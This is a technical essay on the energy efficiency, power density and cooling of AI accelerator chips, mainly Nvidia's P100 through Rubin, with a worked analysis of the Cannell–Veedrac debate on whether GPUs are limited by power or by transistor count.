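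1 ÷ (0.64/14.5 + 0.26/1 + 0.10/2.6) ≈ 2.9

By contrast, people traditionally expect a factor of 8 from three generations of Moore's law. Even infinitely fast arithmetic with no waiting would give a factor of only 3.8. In a test on two Nvidia chips, the V100 and its successor, the A100, the method's predictions came within 20 percent of the measured speed-ups in five of six benchmarks. For the sixth, a recommendation system, the predicted speed-up was 1.8 and the measured speed-up was 1.2.

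The second part of the study tested whether a better design at 12 nanometres could match newer chips. It modelled Galileo, a specialised chip made of many small tiles. Each tile has a simple processor, a unit for matrix arithmetic and some memory, and the tiles send data to each other before it is needed. Galileo leaves out several parts of a GPU that deep learning doesn't need, such as the large register file and the 64-bit arithmetic. The study compared two versions, G7 and G5, with Nvidia's A100 and the lower-power version of the H100.

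| | G7 | A100 | G5 | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process node (nm) | 12 | 7 | 12 | 5 |
| Die area (mm²) | 498 | 840 | 830 | 840 |
| Rated power (W) | 200 | 250 | 350 | 350 |
| Peak 16-bit speed (trillion/s) | 324 | 312 | 590 | 756 |
| Average energy per operation in benchmarks (pJ) | 0.38 | 2.8 | 0.53 | 1.9 |

On average, G7 was 2.5 times as fast as the A100 and 7 times as power-efficient in inference, and 2.2 times as fast and 6 times as power-efficient in training. Compared with the H100, G5 was 1.4 times as fast and 3.8 times as power-efficient in inference, and 1.1 times as fast and 3.0 times as power-efficient in training. G5 did worse than the H100 on one benchmark, training the language model BERT, where the H100 benefited from switching to 8-bit numbers. Galileo could also make that switch.

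These results are less certain for energy than for speed. G5 and the H100 have the same rated power, so if both drew that much, a 1.4-fold gain in speed would mean a 1.4-fold gain in efficiency. The reported 3.8-fold gain depends on a model of how much power Galileo would draw in use. The H100's speed comes from Nvidia's published results, and nobody has measured a finished Galileo chip. Still, the gap between the H100's 1.9 picojoules in benchmarks and the 0.46 implied by its ratings shows how much energy a better design could save. Galileo's efficiency advantage also shrank from 7-fold against a 7-nanometre chip to 3.8-fold against a 5-nanometre one, which suggests the process node still matters.

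### Koomey's law

In 2011, Jonathan Koomey and colleagues published the best-known long-run trend in computing efficiency. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) reports their finding that computations per unit of energy doubled every 1.57 years from 1946 to 2009.

Dennard's rule gives a similar pace. A shrink that doubles density cuts energy per operation by a factor of about 2.8, so efficiency would double about every 1.3 years if a new generation arrived every two years. The agreement is partly luck, since the record begins with vacuum tubes and chipmakers kept the supply voltage at 5 volts for much of the time when they could have followed Dennard's rule.

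After 2000, the doubling time for efficiency lengthened to about 2.7 years, according to estimates that Ho and colleagues cite. This is slower than Dennard's rule predicts, as expected once voltages stopped falling, but faster than the four years that shrinking at a fixed voltage would give. Efficiency gains in supercomputers slowed too. *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (2025) reports that the efficiency of the best machines rose from 4.5 to 65 billion operations per second per watt between late 2013 and 2023. This is a 15-fold gain, compared with about 80-fold if efficiency had doubled every 1.5 years.

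Dally's 1,250-fold gain in 12 years is well above the roughly 200-fold gain that Koomey's original pace would have given. But supercomputer rankings use 64-bit arithmetic throughout, while Dally's comparison moves from 32-bit to 4-bit numbers.

### A floor at 100 femtojoules

Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala (2026) wrote in *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* that Koomey's law is flattening as chips approach an energy floor of around 100 femtojoules (0.1 picojoules) per operation. They used this to argue for new hardware that imitates the brain. One of their two sources for the floor is the paper by Ho and colleagues.

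That paper doesn't support such a floor. The similar number it gives, about 150 femtojoules, is the energy of a 16-bit operation on current chips. It estimates the limit at 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule, or 0.2 femtojoules each. Ho and colleagues use the square rule to convert this to about 3.4 femtojoules for a 16-bit operation, about a thirtieth of the supposed floor.

Existing chips have also gone below this floor. Nvidia's researchers built a small 5-nanometre test chip that reached 95.6 trillion operations per second per watt, or about 10 femtojoules per operation. It used 4-bit numbers, half of them zeros, and ran at only 0.46 volts, so it is not a fair guide to a full-size product. But it is an ordinary digital chip with the kind of transistors the floor is supposed to cover, so a floor in joules per operation means little unless it specifies the number format.

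Ho and colleagues based their own estimate on the energy needed to switch transistors and to charge the wires between them. The switching energy is the energy to switch one transistor reliably, multiplied by the number that must switch for one operation. The wire energy depends on the wires' capacitance, their length and the square of the voltage. Several of these inputs are very uncertain. The number of switches per operation, for example, ranges from 30 to 3,000. The central estimate is that chips could become about 200 times as efficient as the H100, with a range of roughly 40 to 1,000 times within one standard deviation. If efficiency improves by 40 percent a year, chips would reach the central estimate about 16 years after the H100's release, in the late 2030s. The estimate covers only conventional digital chips and excludes reversible computing, which tries to recover the energy of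 each switch instead of losing it as heat.

### Savings that cannot repeat

Energy per operation has room to fall below the H100's, but the methods of the past decade may not be enough to get there. Number formats went from 32 bits to 4 in three halvings, and only two more are possible before reaching a single bit. The scale factors also take up a growing share of the bits as formats get shorter. If Nvidia kept one 8-bit factor for every 16 numbers, going from 4 bits to 2 would reduce the average length, including the factor, from 4.5 bits to 2.5. This would cut storage and data movement by a factor of 1.8 instead of 2.

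The Next Platform reported that Dally earlier expected inference to move to 4-bit integers and not go much lower, because accuracy suffers below that. In 2026 he said that numbers could become "quite a bit" shorter than 4 bits, and that clever coding can store some values in less than one bit on average. He declined to discuss upcoming chips and conceded that the step after 4 bits is "going to be harder" than the earlier ones. His first forecast proved too cautious, so the second may be right, but he works for a company that needs further gains to sell new chips.

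Larger instructions can save even less additional energy. Dally put the overhead of fetching and decoding instructions at about 11 percent on Nvidia's current GPUs, so eliminating it would make them only about 1.1 times as efficient.

In 2024 he expected better sparsity, number formats and data movement to make hardware another ten times more efficient. Over the previous 12 years, shorter numbers, larger instructions and sparsity had together sped up chips by a factor of 800. Without new process nodes, a tenfold gain would sustain the 40 percent annual trend for about seven years.

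## Power per unit area in AI chips

A chip can use less energy per operation and still draw more power per unit area, if the number of operations per second in that area grows faster than the energy per operation falls. This happened with Nvidia's accelerators. Epoch AI lists the P100, released in 2016, at 21 trillion 16-bit operations per second, and the H100, released in 2022, at 990 trillion. Each square millimetre of the H100 does about 35 times as many operations per second, and each operation takes about a twentieth of the energy (0.71 picojoules instead of 14). Power per unit area therefore rose by a factor of about 35 ÷ 20, or 1.75.

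Transistor density also rose between those two chips, which fits the claim that Moore's law raises power per unit area in AI chips. But two chips are too few to tell whether one rise caused the other, and the evidence from Nvidia's full series is more mixed.

### Nvidia's chips from 2016 to 2026

| Chip | Year | Node | Transistors (billion) | Total die area (mm²) | TDP (W) | Million transistors per mm² | W per mm² |
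|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 16 nm | 15.3 | 610 | 300 | 25 | 0.49 |
| V100 | 2017 | 12 nm | 21.1 | 815 | 300 | 26 | 0.37 |
| A100 | 2020 | 7 nm | 54.2 | 826 | 400 | 66 | 0.48 |
| H100 | 2022 | 4N | 80 | 814 | 700 | 98 | 0.86 |
| B200 | 2024 | 4NP | 208 | about 1,600 | 1,000 | 130 | 0.63 |
| Blackwell Ultra | 2025 | 4NP | 208 | about 1,600 | 1,400 | 130 | 0.88 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 3 nm | 336 | about 1,600 | 1,800–2,300 | 210 | 1.1–1.4 |

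The P100 figures come from Nvidia's *Inside Pascal* (2016), and the A100 and H100 figures come from Nvidia (2022). Wccftech's *NVIDIA Hopper H100 With 4th Gen Tensor Core Is Twice As Fast* gives the V100's transistor count and area.

The die areas of the last three chips are estimates, because Nvidia doesn't publish them. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture and B200/B100 Accelerators Announced* describes the B200 as two dies, each as large as a lithography machine can print in one exposure, which puts each above 800 square millimetres. HWCooling's *Nvidia unveils its most powerful GPU yet* (2026) gives around 800 for each of Rubin's two dies. A machine can expose at most 858 square millimetres at once, so the true densities could be up to 7 percent lower than those in the table.

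Rubin's power rating is also unsettled. Nvidia assumes 1,800 watts per GPU in a June 2026 datasheet. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct* reported a rise to 2,300 watts, with faster clocks and memory. The higher figure fits better with the 227 kilowatts that Nvidia allots to a rack of 72 Rubin GPUs. At 1,800 watts each, the GPUs would draw 130 kilowatts and leave 97 kilowatts for everything else. In a comparable rack of Blackwell GPUs, everything else takes only about 34 kilowatts.

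### Transistor density and power density

Between the P100 and the H100, transistor density rose by a factor of 3.9 and power density by a factor of 1.75. Under Dennard scaling, power density would have stayed constant.

Transistor density and power density didn't always move in the same direction. The V100 had slightly more transistors per square millimetre than the P100, but its power density was a quarter lower because it used the same 300 watts on a chip a third larger. The B200 has 32 percent more transistors per square millimetre than the H100 but 27 percent lower power density. Blackwell Ultra has the same transistor count and chip area as the B200, but its power density is 40 percent higher.

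The pattern is clearer over the whole decade. If voltage and clock speed stay fixed, power density should grow with the square root of transistor density. Rubin has 8.4 times the transistor density of the P100. The table below starts from the P100's 0.49 watts per square millimetre and applies three rules to a chip of Rubin's size.

| Rule | Power density (W/mm²) | Power of a 1,600 mm² chip (W) |
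|---|---|---|
| Dennard scaling | 0.49 | 790 |
| Fixed voltage and clock speed | 1.42 | 2,300 |
| Power density proportional to transistor density | 4.1 | 6,600 |
| Rubin as rated | 1.1–1.4 | 1,800–2,300 |

The fixed-voltage rule does well here, though its close match at 2,300 watts is partly luck, because it leaves out leakage, memory and changes in clock speed. It is a poor guide to any single product. For the B200 it predicts 1.1 watts per square millimetre, nearly twice the real figure. Still, it is the best short description of the trend since 2016, in which power per unit area has grown roughly as the square root of transistor density.

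### How much of the growth is area

A chip's power is its area times its power density, so growth in power splits into those two factors. The next table shows this split for each step in the series, using the 1,800-watt rating for Rubin.

| Step | Power | Die area | Power density | Transistor density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 to V100 | × 1.00 | × 1.34 | × 0.75 | × 1.03 |
| V100 to A100 | × 1.33 | × 1.01 | × 1.32 | × 2.5 |
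| A100 to H100 | × 1.75 | × 0.99 | × 1.78 | × 1.5 |
| H100 to B200 | × 1.43 | × 1.97 | × 0.73 | × 1.3 |
| B200 to Rubin | × 1.80 | × 1.00 | × 1.80 | × 1.6 |
| P100 to Rubin | × 6.0 | × 2.6 | × 2.3 | × 8.4 |

Power per chip rose sixfold, or about 2.6 doublings. Larger area accounted for 1.4 of those doublings and higher power density for 1.2. With the 2,300-watt rating, power rose 7.7-fold, and area and power density contributed about equally.

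The table also shows why power density grows in jumps. The V100 was already close to the largest die a lithography machine can print, so the next two generations had to fit any extra power into about the same area, and power density rose both times. The B200 nearly doubled the area by adding a second die, and its power density fell even though it drew 300 watts more. Rubin still has two dies, and its power density rose again.

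More silicon per package accounts for over half of the growth in rated power since the H100. Rubin's rated power is 2.6 to 3.3 times the H100's, or 1.4 to 1.7 doublings, and the second die accounts for one of those doublings. A second die makes a chip harder to power and adds to the electricity bill, but it does not raise power per unit area. The climb from 300 watts to 2,300 includes both added silicon and higher power per unit area, so it overstates how much power per unit area has grown.

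Transistor counts also have to be corrected for area. Rubin has 22 times as many transistors as the P100, with 8.4 times the density and 2.6 times the area. Power rose only 6 to 7.7 times, so the average power per transistor fell by a factor of about three to four.

### Memory, hot spots and the choice of rating

All of these figures divide a package's rated power by the area of its processor dies, and this can mislead in several ways.

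The memory stacks take a growing share of the rated power. At 5 picojoules per bit, the figure Ho and colleagues gave for reading DRAM, the P100's memory would use about 29 watts at its full speed of 732 gigabytes per second, the H100's would use 120 watts at 3 terabytes per second, and Rubin's would use 880 watts at its maximum of 22 terabytes per second. Subtracting this power leaves an average of 0.71 watts per square millimetre for the H100's die and 0.58 or 0.89 for Rubin's dies, depending on which rating is right. This probably subtracts too much for Rubin, because newer memory tends to use less energy per bit and the main dies use some of the energy to send and receive the data. Even so, much of the apparent rise since the H100 may be heat from memory.

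Power per unit area also varies across a chip, so the average understates it in the hottest spots. Caches give off less heat than arithmetic circuits, and some of the die is permanently switched off. The H100 has 144 processor blocks, but Nvidia enables only 132 of them in the version for large servers, which lets it sell dies with a few defects. If half of the H100's 700 watts came from a quarter of its area, that quarter would use 1.7 watts per square millimetre, twice the average.

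The case for the claim is stronger for single transistors. *ETCInfer* (Lu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which transistors heated themselves by 12 °C at 7 nanometres and by 17 °C at 5 nanometres, because smaller devices store less heat and have fewer paths for it to escape. The heat slowed the 5-nanometre circuits by up to 39 percent, compared with 25 percent at 7 nanometres. However, the transistors differed in shape as well as size. The 5-nanometre devices had gates wrapped all the way round the channel, a design that TSMC's 5-nanometre chips do not use.

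The power rating matters most, because Nvidia chooses it. The company sells the H100 die in a plug-in card rated at 350 watts, or 0.43 watts per square millimetre, which is half the rating of the server version. The equivalent P100 card was rated at 250 watts, or 0.41 watts per square millimetre. Between these two plug-in cards, power density rose 5 percent while transistor density nearly quadrupled.

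Blackwell's range is even wider. Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Fully-Enabled Blackwell B200 GPUs Consume Up To 1200W* reports that Nvidia offered Blackwell at 700, 1,000 and 1,200 watts, or 0.44, 0.63 and 0.75 watts per square millimetre, and that the 700-watt version was about 70 percent as fast as the 1,200-watt one. This spread within one design is about as large as the rise from the P100 to the H100. Rubin's reported 500-watt increase would also be a change in power within one design, made after Nvidia had fixed the number of transistors.

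Operators can also lower the power of chips they already own. Nvidia's GPUs have a MaxP setting for the highest power and a MaxQ setting for the most work per watt.

### Dies, packages, racks and buildings

Power per unit area also depends on which area one divides by. The P100's package, which includes its memory, measures 55 by 55 millimetres, five times the area of the die. The table uses a floor area of 0.72 square metres (0.6 by 1.2 metres) for each rack and assumes 50,000 square metres for the building.

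| Area | Power | W per mm² |
|---|---|---|
| P100 die | 300 W | 0.49 |
| P100 package | 300 W | 0.10 |
| Floor under a Blackwell rack | 120 kW | 0.17 |
| Floor under a Rubin rack | 227 kW | 0.32 |
| Floor under a planned Rubin Ultra rack | 600 kW | 0.83 |
| Floor of a 100-megawatt data centre | 100 MW | 0.002 |

Chips with stacked dies make even the smallest of these areas ambiguous. AMD's MI300X, a 750-watt rival to the H100, has eight computing dies of about 115 square millimetres each on top of four base dies of about 370 each. Its power density is 0.82 watts per square millimetre if only the computing dies are counted, 0.51 over the area the stack covers, and 0.31 if all the silicon is counted. The 0.51 figure matters for cooling because the heat has to leave through the top of the stack, so counting all the silicon understates the heat each square millimetre of that surface must carry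 away.

Power per rack has risen much faster than power per unit of die area. 3DTested's *Nvidia shows off Rubin Ultra with 600,000-Watt Kyber racks and infrastructure* (2025) gives about 120 kilowatts for Blackwell racks and up to 600 kilowatts for Rubin Ultra racks, due in 2027. If a Rubin Ultra rack took up a normal rack's floor space, its power per unit of floor area would be almost as high as the power per unit area of an H100 die.

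The fivefold increase in rack power is mainly because Nvidia is putting more silicon in each rack. A Blackwell rack holds 72 GPUs with about 0.12 square metres of processor silicon in total. Under the plan Nvidia announced in 2025, a Rubin Ultra rack would hold 576 dies, or 0.46 square metres. That is four times the silicon, so power per square millimetre would rise by a factor of only 1.25. The plan may be out of date, because the first Rubin racks, which observers expected at the time to use the same infrastructure as Blackwell racks, now need nearly twice the power.

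Nvidia packs racks this tightly so that GPUs can exchange data over short copper links, which are fast and save energy. Transistor density has little to do with this choice. An operator short of cooling could spread the same chips over more racks, and the total power would hardly change.

Power per square metre is nearly meaningless for a whole site. Nvidia expects a 100-megawatt site to hold 40,000 Rubin GPUs, whose processor dies would together cover about 64 square metres. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) identifies energy supply and grid connection capacity as the main constraints on AI data centres. Both depend on total megawatts, so a larger building doesn't relieve them.

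The site's 100 megawatts, divided among 40,000 GPUs, comes to 2.5 kilowatts each, including cooling and networking. If every rack of 72 GPUs drew its rated 227 kilowatts, the racks alone would need 126 megawatts. Nvidia can fit them in because it doesn't expect every rack to draw its full rating at once, and because it runs the GPUs below their maximum.

### What cooling can remove

Engineers usually give cooling limits in watts per square centimetre, and 1 watt per square millimetre equals 100 watts per square centimetre. The H100 averages 86 watts per square centimetre and Rubin 113 to 144.

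Heat flows from the transistors through the silicon and a layer of thermal paste or metal into a heat sink, and from there into air or liquid. The flow is proportional to the difference in temperature:

heat removed per cm² = (chip temperature − coolant temperature) ÷ thermal resistance

The most heat per unit area that a cooling method can remove depends on how hot the chip may get, how cold the coolant is and how well the parts between them conduct heat. The figures below are rough.

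| Method | Heat removed (W/cm²) | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Air blown through a finned heat sink | up to about 100 | H100, 86 |
| Liquid pumped through a cold plate on the chip | about 100 to 300 | Rubin, 113–144 |
| Liquid pumped through channels in the silicon | several hundred | 790 in a 1981 experiment at Stanford |

Air is a poor coolant. At server fan speeds, it removes roughly a hundredth of a watt per square centimetre of surface for each degree of difference between the surface and the air. With a difference of 40 °C, an H100 needs more than 200 square centimetres of metal fins for every square centimetre of chip. Air also holds little heat. Removing 227 kilowatts from a Rubin rack with air that warms by 15 °C would take about 12.6 cubic metres per second, which means a wind of some 35 kilometres an hour through the front of the rack. Water warming by 10 °C would remove the same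 heat at 5.4 litres per second.

A cold plate is a metal block that sits on the chip and has fine channels for water to run through. Nvidia cools its Rubin racks entirely this way, with water that enters at 45 °C. If the silicon must stay below 85 °C, this water leaves a temperature difference of 40 °C for removing heat, while 30 °C air leaves 55 °C. For Rubin, the total thermal resistance between the chip and the water can be at most 0.28 to 0.36 °C for each watt per square centimetre, about half the limit for an air-cooled H100.

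Nvidia accepts the narrower gap because the site can then release heat directly to the outside air for much of the year instead of running chillers. Nvidia says a site in Ireland might need extra cooling only in the hottest weeks, while one in Arizona might need it for much of the year.

The same trade-off applies to air-cooled rooms. Lu and colleagues cite estimates that cooling takes 30 to 40 percent of a data centre's power, and that raising the room temperature from 20–25 °C to about 41 °C would cut cooling energy by up to 56 percent. But a heat sink that can just cool an H100 running at 700 watts in 30 °C air can handle only 560 watts at 41 °C. Above that, the chip lowers its clock speed and voltage to avoid overheating, and jobs take longer. Lu and colleagues built software that sets the room temperature before a job starts, then adjusts clock speeds and the amount of work per step.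 In simulations and validation tests, it cut the combined energy of GPUs and cooling by up to 33 percent.

Hotter chips therefore don't necessarily take more energy to cool. A Rubin rack gives off nearly twice as much heat as a Blackwell rack, but a site that cools it with 45 °C water may spend a smaller share of its power on cooling than an ordinary air-cooled room.

Channels cut into the silicon let water cool the chip without paste or metal in between. The Stanford experiment reached 790 watts per square centimetre (7.9 watts per square millimetre), over five times Rubin's average, with the silicon about 71 °C above the incoming water. Zhirnov and colleagues' practical limit of several watts per square millimetre is of the same order. Cooling limits will therefore not soon stop transistor density from rising, although cooling makes each further increase more expensive. Stacked dies are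 harder to cool because heat from the lower layers has to pass through the upper ones.

### The energy to make a square centimetre

In chip manufacturing, "energy per unit area" means the electricity a factory uses for each square centimetre of wafer. Moore's law affects this quantity quite directly.

The energy needed to make a wafer rises with almost every node because smaller transistors take more manufacturing steps. A factory builds a chip in dozens of patterned layers, and each one needs its own coating, exposure, etching and cleaning. Some features are too fine for a single exposure, so manufacturers print them in two or more passes. Extreme ultraviolet machines avoid this, but each draws more than a megawatt to produce a few hundred watts of usable light. Imec estimated in 2020 that the electricity needed per wafer would rise about 3.5-fold between the 28-nanometre and 2-nanometre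 generations.

The energy needed to make a square centimetre of chip has gone up, but transistor density has grown much more. Nvidia's 28-nanometre K40 had 13 million transistors per square millimetre and Rubin has 210 million, a 16-fold rise. So the energy to make each transistor has fallen by more than a factor of four.

*Carbon Per Transistor (CPT)* (ElSayed, Elsayed and Abdelgawad, 2025) cites more than 450 kilowatt-hours to manufacture a 5-nanometre wafer, or about 0.64 kilowatt-hours per square centimetre for a standard 707-square-centimetre wafer. This figure is almost certainly too low. TSMC used about 25 billion kilowatt-hours in 2023 and shipped the equivalent of about 12 million standard wafers. That averages roughly 2,000 kilowatt-hours per wafer, or 2.9 per square centimetre, even with older and simpler nodes included.

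Suppose that a wafer of H100 dies takes 3,000 kilowatt-hours to make. About 63 dies fit on it, and if 60 percent of them work, each working die takes about 80 kilowatt-hours. An H100 running at 700 watts uses that much energy in less than five days. Over five years at an average of 60 percent of that power, it uses about 18,400 kilowatt-hours.

| H100 | Per chip (kWh) | Per cm² of die (kWh) |
|---|---|---|
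| Making the main die | 80 | 10 |
| Running it for five years | 18,400 | 2,260 |

The memory stacks contain several times as much silicon as the main die, and packaging takes energy too. Even if these raised manufacturing energy to five times the figure for the die, it would be only about 2 percent of the electricity the chip uses in service. Manufacturing takes more energy with each new node, but it remains a small part of total energy use for an accelerator that runs day and night.

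ElSayed and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion for desktop and laptop processors, reporting that manufacturing causes far more emissions than use. Their result depends on an arithmetic error of a factor of 1,000. They assumed five years of use at eight hours a day and 0.4 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour. Under these assumptions, an Intel desktop processor drawing 125 to 253 watts would cause 730 to 1,480 kilograms of emissions, but their table lists 0.73 to 1.48 kilograms. The corrected emissions from use are 12 to 25 times the 60 kilograms they give for manufacturing. Even for Apple's M3, which draws about 20 watts, use causes more than twice the emissions of manufacturing.

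## Whether AI chips are limited by transistors or by power

The claim that AI will hit an energy limit because Moore's law is ending combines a statement about transistors with one about power. Jacob Cannell and a writer using the name Veedrac debated both statements in late 2021, and neither accepted the whole claim. Veedrac expected transistor density to keep rising, while Cannell thought GPUs had already reached a power limit, regardless of what happened to Moore's law.

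### Veedrac's case for more transistors

Veedrac's 2021 post *Moore's Law, AI, and the pace of progress* put the doubling time of transistor density at 2.5 years. Veedrac was replying to people who thought that chip scaling had stalled and that AI progress would stall with it. Under the industry's roadmap, transistors would keep shrinking until about 2028, when a square millimetre would hold around a billion of them. Nvidia's GPUs had about 50 million per square millimetre at the time, so density could still grow 20-fold. After that, manufacturers could stack layers of logic. A block 30 millimetres square with 100 layers would hold roughly 100 trillion transistors, over a thousand times as many as Nvidia's H100.

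The post did not deal with operations per joule, as Veedrac acknowledged in the discussion below it. This matters for the stacked block because, if each of its transistors used as much power as one in the H100, the block would draw about 875 kilowatts, or 970 watts per square millimetre of its top surface. In the Stanford experiment, water flowing through channels in the silicon removed less than a hundredth as much heat per square millimetre, so most of the block would have to be memory or sit idle.

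### Cannell's objection

Cannell replied that new GPU designs were "already energy limited", and that this was the main constraint their engineers cared about. A GPU's power limit depends on how much power its buyers can supply and how much heat they can remove. He argued that if a new process doubles density without doubling efficiency, the extra transistors only add dark silicon. He saw signs of this in Nvidia's dies, which had more and more specialised circuits for matrix arithmetic and ray tracing.

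Cannell also argued that the power limit could not rise much. He wrote that Nvidia could not sell a consumer GPU that drew 3 kilowatts, and that data-centre GPUs were even more constrained, with the A100 at 250 watts. But 250 watts was the rating of the plug-in card, and the server version was already at 400. Nvidia now rates Rubin at 1,800 watts or more, so the limit on a single data-centre chip could rise much further than Cannell thought. The dark silicon forecasts of the early 2010s also underestimated how far chip power could rise.

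### Veedrac's reply

Veedrac distinguished between supplying power to a device and removing heat from it. A small processor running off a watch battery turns all its power into heat, but the battery, not cooling, limits it. Veedrac also disputed the evidence from specialised circuits. A GPU can run its ray-tracing and general-purpose circuits at the same time, and Nvidia builds the specialised ones because they do more work per transistor and per watt.

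The main reply was that a chip's efficiency depends on how much power it runs at. Nvidia ran its fastest desktop GPUs at such high power that doubling it would have fallen far short of doubling their speed, and halving it would have slowed them only a little. Laptop GPUs used the same dies at lower power and were much more efficient. So a designer with more transistors, even if they were no better than the old ones, could run them all more slowly at a lower voltage and still gain performance within the same power limit.

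Cannell answered that he had assumed a fixed clock, since GPU clock speeds had barely changed for years. At a fixed clock, twice as many active transistors do twice the work and use twice the power. Veedrac agreed that the gain from slowing the clock "would quickly vanish in the face of exponential trends". They still disagreed about whether the GPUs of 2021 had already used up that gain.

### Twice the units at half the clock

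A simple example shows how large the gain can be. Suppose a chip with one set of arithmetic units uses 100 watts at full clock speed and 1 volt, 80 for switching and 20 for leakage. Switching power is proportional to clock speed times voltage squared. Suppose also that leakage power is proportional to voltage, and that the voltage can drop to 0.75 volts as the clock falls to 72 percent of its maximum, but no lower, even at slower clocks.

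| Active sets of units | Clock | Voltage | Switching (W) | Leakage (W) | Total (W) | Throughput |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1.00 | 80 | 20 | 100 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 50% | 1.00 | 80 | 40 | 120 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 50% | 0.75 | 45 | 30 | 75 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 74% | 0.77 | 69 | 31 | 100 | 1.48 |
| 2.1 | 72% | 0.75 | 68 | 32 | 100 | 1.52 |

Two sets of transistors at half the clock do the same work as one set at full clock. At the old voltage they use 20 percent more power than the single set, because twice as many transistors leak. At 0.75 volts they use 25 percent less. If the designer uses the full 100 watts, throughput rises by 48 percent, compared with no increase on Cannell's account and a doubling on a naive reading of Moore's law.

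After that, more transistors bring almost no gain. At the voltage floor, a slower clock no longer lowers the energy of each switch, and each operation loses more energy to leakage because it takes longer. With 100 watts, the chip does best running 2.1 sets at 72 percent of full clock. Doubling the transistors again, to four sets, would add only another 3 percent, and nearly half of them would have to be switched off. So in this example Veedrac is right about the first doubling and Cannell about the next.

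### Where real GPUs sit on the curve

Real GPUs have a voltage floor much like this one. *Going green* (2022), a study of tuning GPU programs to save energy, measured the A100's voltage at each clock speed and found that it stayed flat up to 72 percent of the maximum clock, then rose. The study also timed matrix multiplication under thousands of combinations of code settings and clock speeds. On the A100, giving up 27.5 percent of the speed improved energy efficiency by 50.9 percent.

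The worked example predicts almost the same trade, a 28 percent loss of speed for a 52 percent gain in efficiency. The close match is partly coincidence, since the example uses round numbers for voltage and the measured configurations differed in their code as well as their clock speeds. Another Nvidia GPU in the study, the RTX A4000, gained only 5.8 percent in efficiency for a similar loss of speed, probably because its 140-watt power limit already kept it close to its efficient range.

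Language models behave similarly. *GreenLLM* (2025) reports that a model with 14 billion parameters on an A100 used the least energy to read the user's prompt at 0.95 to 1.05 gigahertz, about 70 percent of the maximum clock speed. Energy use rose at lower and higher speeds. The paper approximates power as the cube of the clock speed, which would mean that a slower clock always saves energy. That rule assumes voltage keeps falling with the clock speed, so it fails once the voltage reaches its floor.

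Afzal, Li and Panzlaff (2026), in *Modeling and Chasing the Energy-Efficiency Sweet Spots in Modern GPUs*, fitted a formula to measurements from four Nvidia GPUs. Power starts from a baseline W₀, which the chip draws at any clock, and rises in a straight line up to a transition clock f₀. Above f₀ it gains an extra term, a × (f − f₀)². If speed is proportional to the clock, setting the derivative of speed divided by power to zero gives the most efficient clock:

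f = √(f₀² + W₀ ÷ a)

(The paper gives a shorter approximation without f₀².) The most efficient clock is therefore never below the transition, and a chip with a large baseline should run faster to spread that baseline over more work. The efficient range was narrower on the H100 and H200 than on the older A100 and A40. Veedrac's trade may therefore be shrinking, although these tests used molecular simulations and a stress test, which are a rough guide to neural networks.

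The H100 still runs well past its most efficient point at full power. Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era*, capped 16 H100s at 200 to 700 watts each while the chips multiplied large matrices in 64-bit arithmetic. Speed rose steeply up to 400 watts, but going from 500 to 700 watts increased it by only 21 percent for 40 percent more power.

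Some programs are limited by memory bandwidth rather than by transistors or power. In a test that mostly moved data to and from memory, the H100 needed only about 350 watts to reach its full memory bandwidth. More power or more transistors for arithmetic would not have made the test run much faster.

### Sixty-four cores on 85 watts

Cannell's side has better support from tests of a chip made by Tenstorrent, which sells AI accelerators. In *Demystifying the Impact of Physical Non-Idealities on Kernel Performance*, Kuruppu, Dangi and colleagues (October 2026) ran matrix multiplication on one Wormhole chip, which has 64 cores, a nominal clock of 1 gigahertz and a default power limit of 85 watts. They switched on between 1 and 64 cores, gave each the same amount of work, and read the clock and power from the chip's own sensors. They repeated the test in a precise mode, which passes each multiplication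 through the circuit several times, and a fast mode, which passes it through once.

| All 64 cores active | Precise mode | Fast mode |
|---|---|---|
| Clock, as a share of nominal | 57% | 86% |
| Throughput (trillion operations per second) | about 31 | about 60 |
| Share of the 64 trillion peak | about half | about 94% |

(The fast-mode figures don't quite fit together, since 64 cores at 86 percent of the clock could do at most 55 trillion.)

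In precise mode the chip reached its power limit with 32 cores on. Turning on the other 32 lowered the clock to 57 percent of its earlier speed, so the total number of core cycles per second rose by only about 14 percent. Veedrac's argument allows for a gain, but this one is much smaller than the 48 percent in the example, probably because the voltage barely moved. At constant voltage the clock would have halved. If the chip was exactly at its limit with 32 cores, a fall to 57 percent implies that the voltage dropped by only about 6 percent.

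The comparison between modes also supports Cannell's argument. With the same silicon and power limit, the arithmetic that used less energy per operation ran nearly twice as fast. However, all 64 cores ran at once, and the firmware slowed them all down rather than leaving any dark.

Kuruppu and colleagues found the H100 limited by power as well. They changed FlashAttention, a widely used program for one of the main steps in language models, so that pairs of processor blocks shared each load of data instead of fetching it separately. The program ran up to 3 percent faster, but the arithmetic circuits were no busier than before. Moving less data had saved power, which let the chip run at a higher clock speed, and saving power would not have sped up a chip limited only by its transistors.

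### Choosing a power limit for 83,000 GPUs

An operator with a fixed electricity supply can make Veedrac's trade without waiting for denser chips, by buying more GPUs and running each at lower power. Meta did this at a 150-megawatt site, as its engineers describe in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, May 2026). The GPUs were Nvidia's GB200 version of Blackwell, with a power limit of up to 1,200 watts each.

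The engineers had to choose a power limit before the chips arrived. They simulated training large models at several limits and multiplied the speed of one GPU by the number of GPUs that would fit within the site's power. The column for GPUs that fit can be calculated from the other two.

| Limit per GPU (W) | Speed of one GPU | GPUs that fit | Cluster throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,200 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
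| 1,000 | 95 | 115 | 109 |
| 900 | 88 | 120 | 106 |

The best power limit was about 1,000 watts per GPU. Cutting the limit by a sixth makes room for less than 20 percent more GPUs, because each one also needs power for processors, network equipment and cooling. In the engineers' plan for a 960-watt limit, each GPU accounted for about 1,370 watts of rack power. This overhead raises the best limit for a site, just as a large baseline power draw raises a chip's most efficient clock speed.

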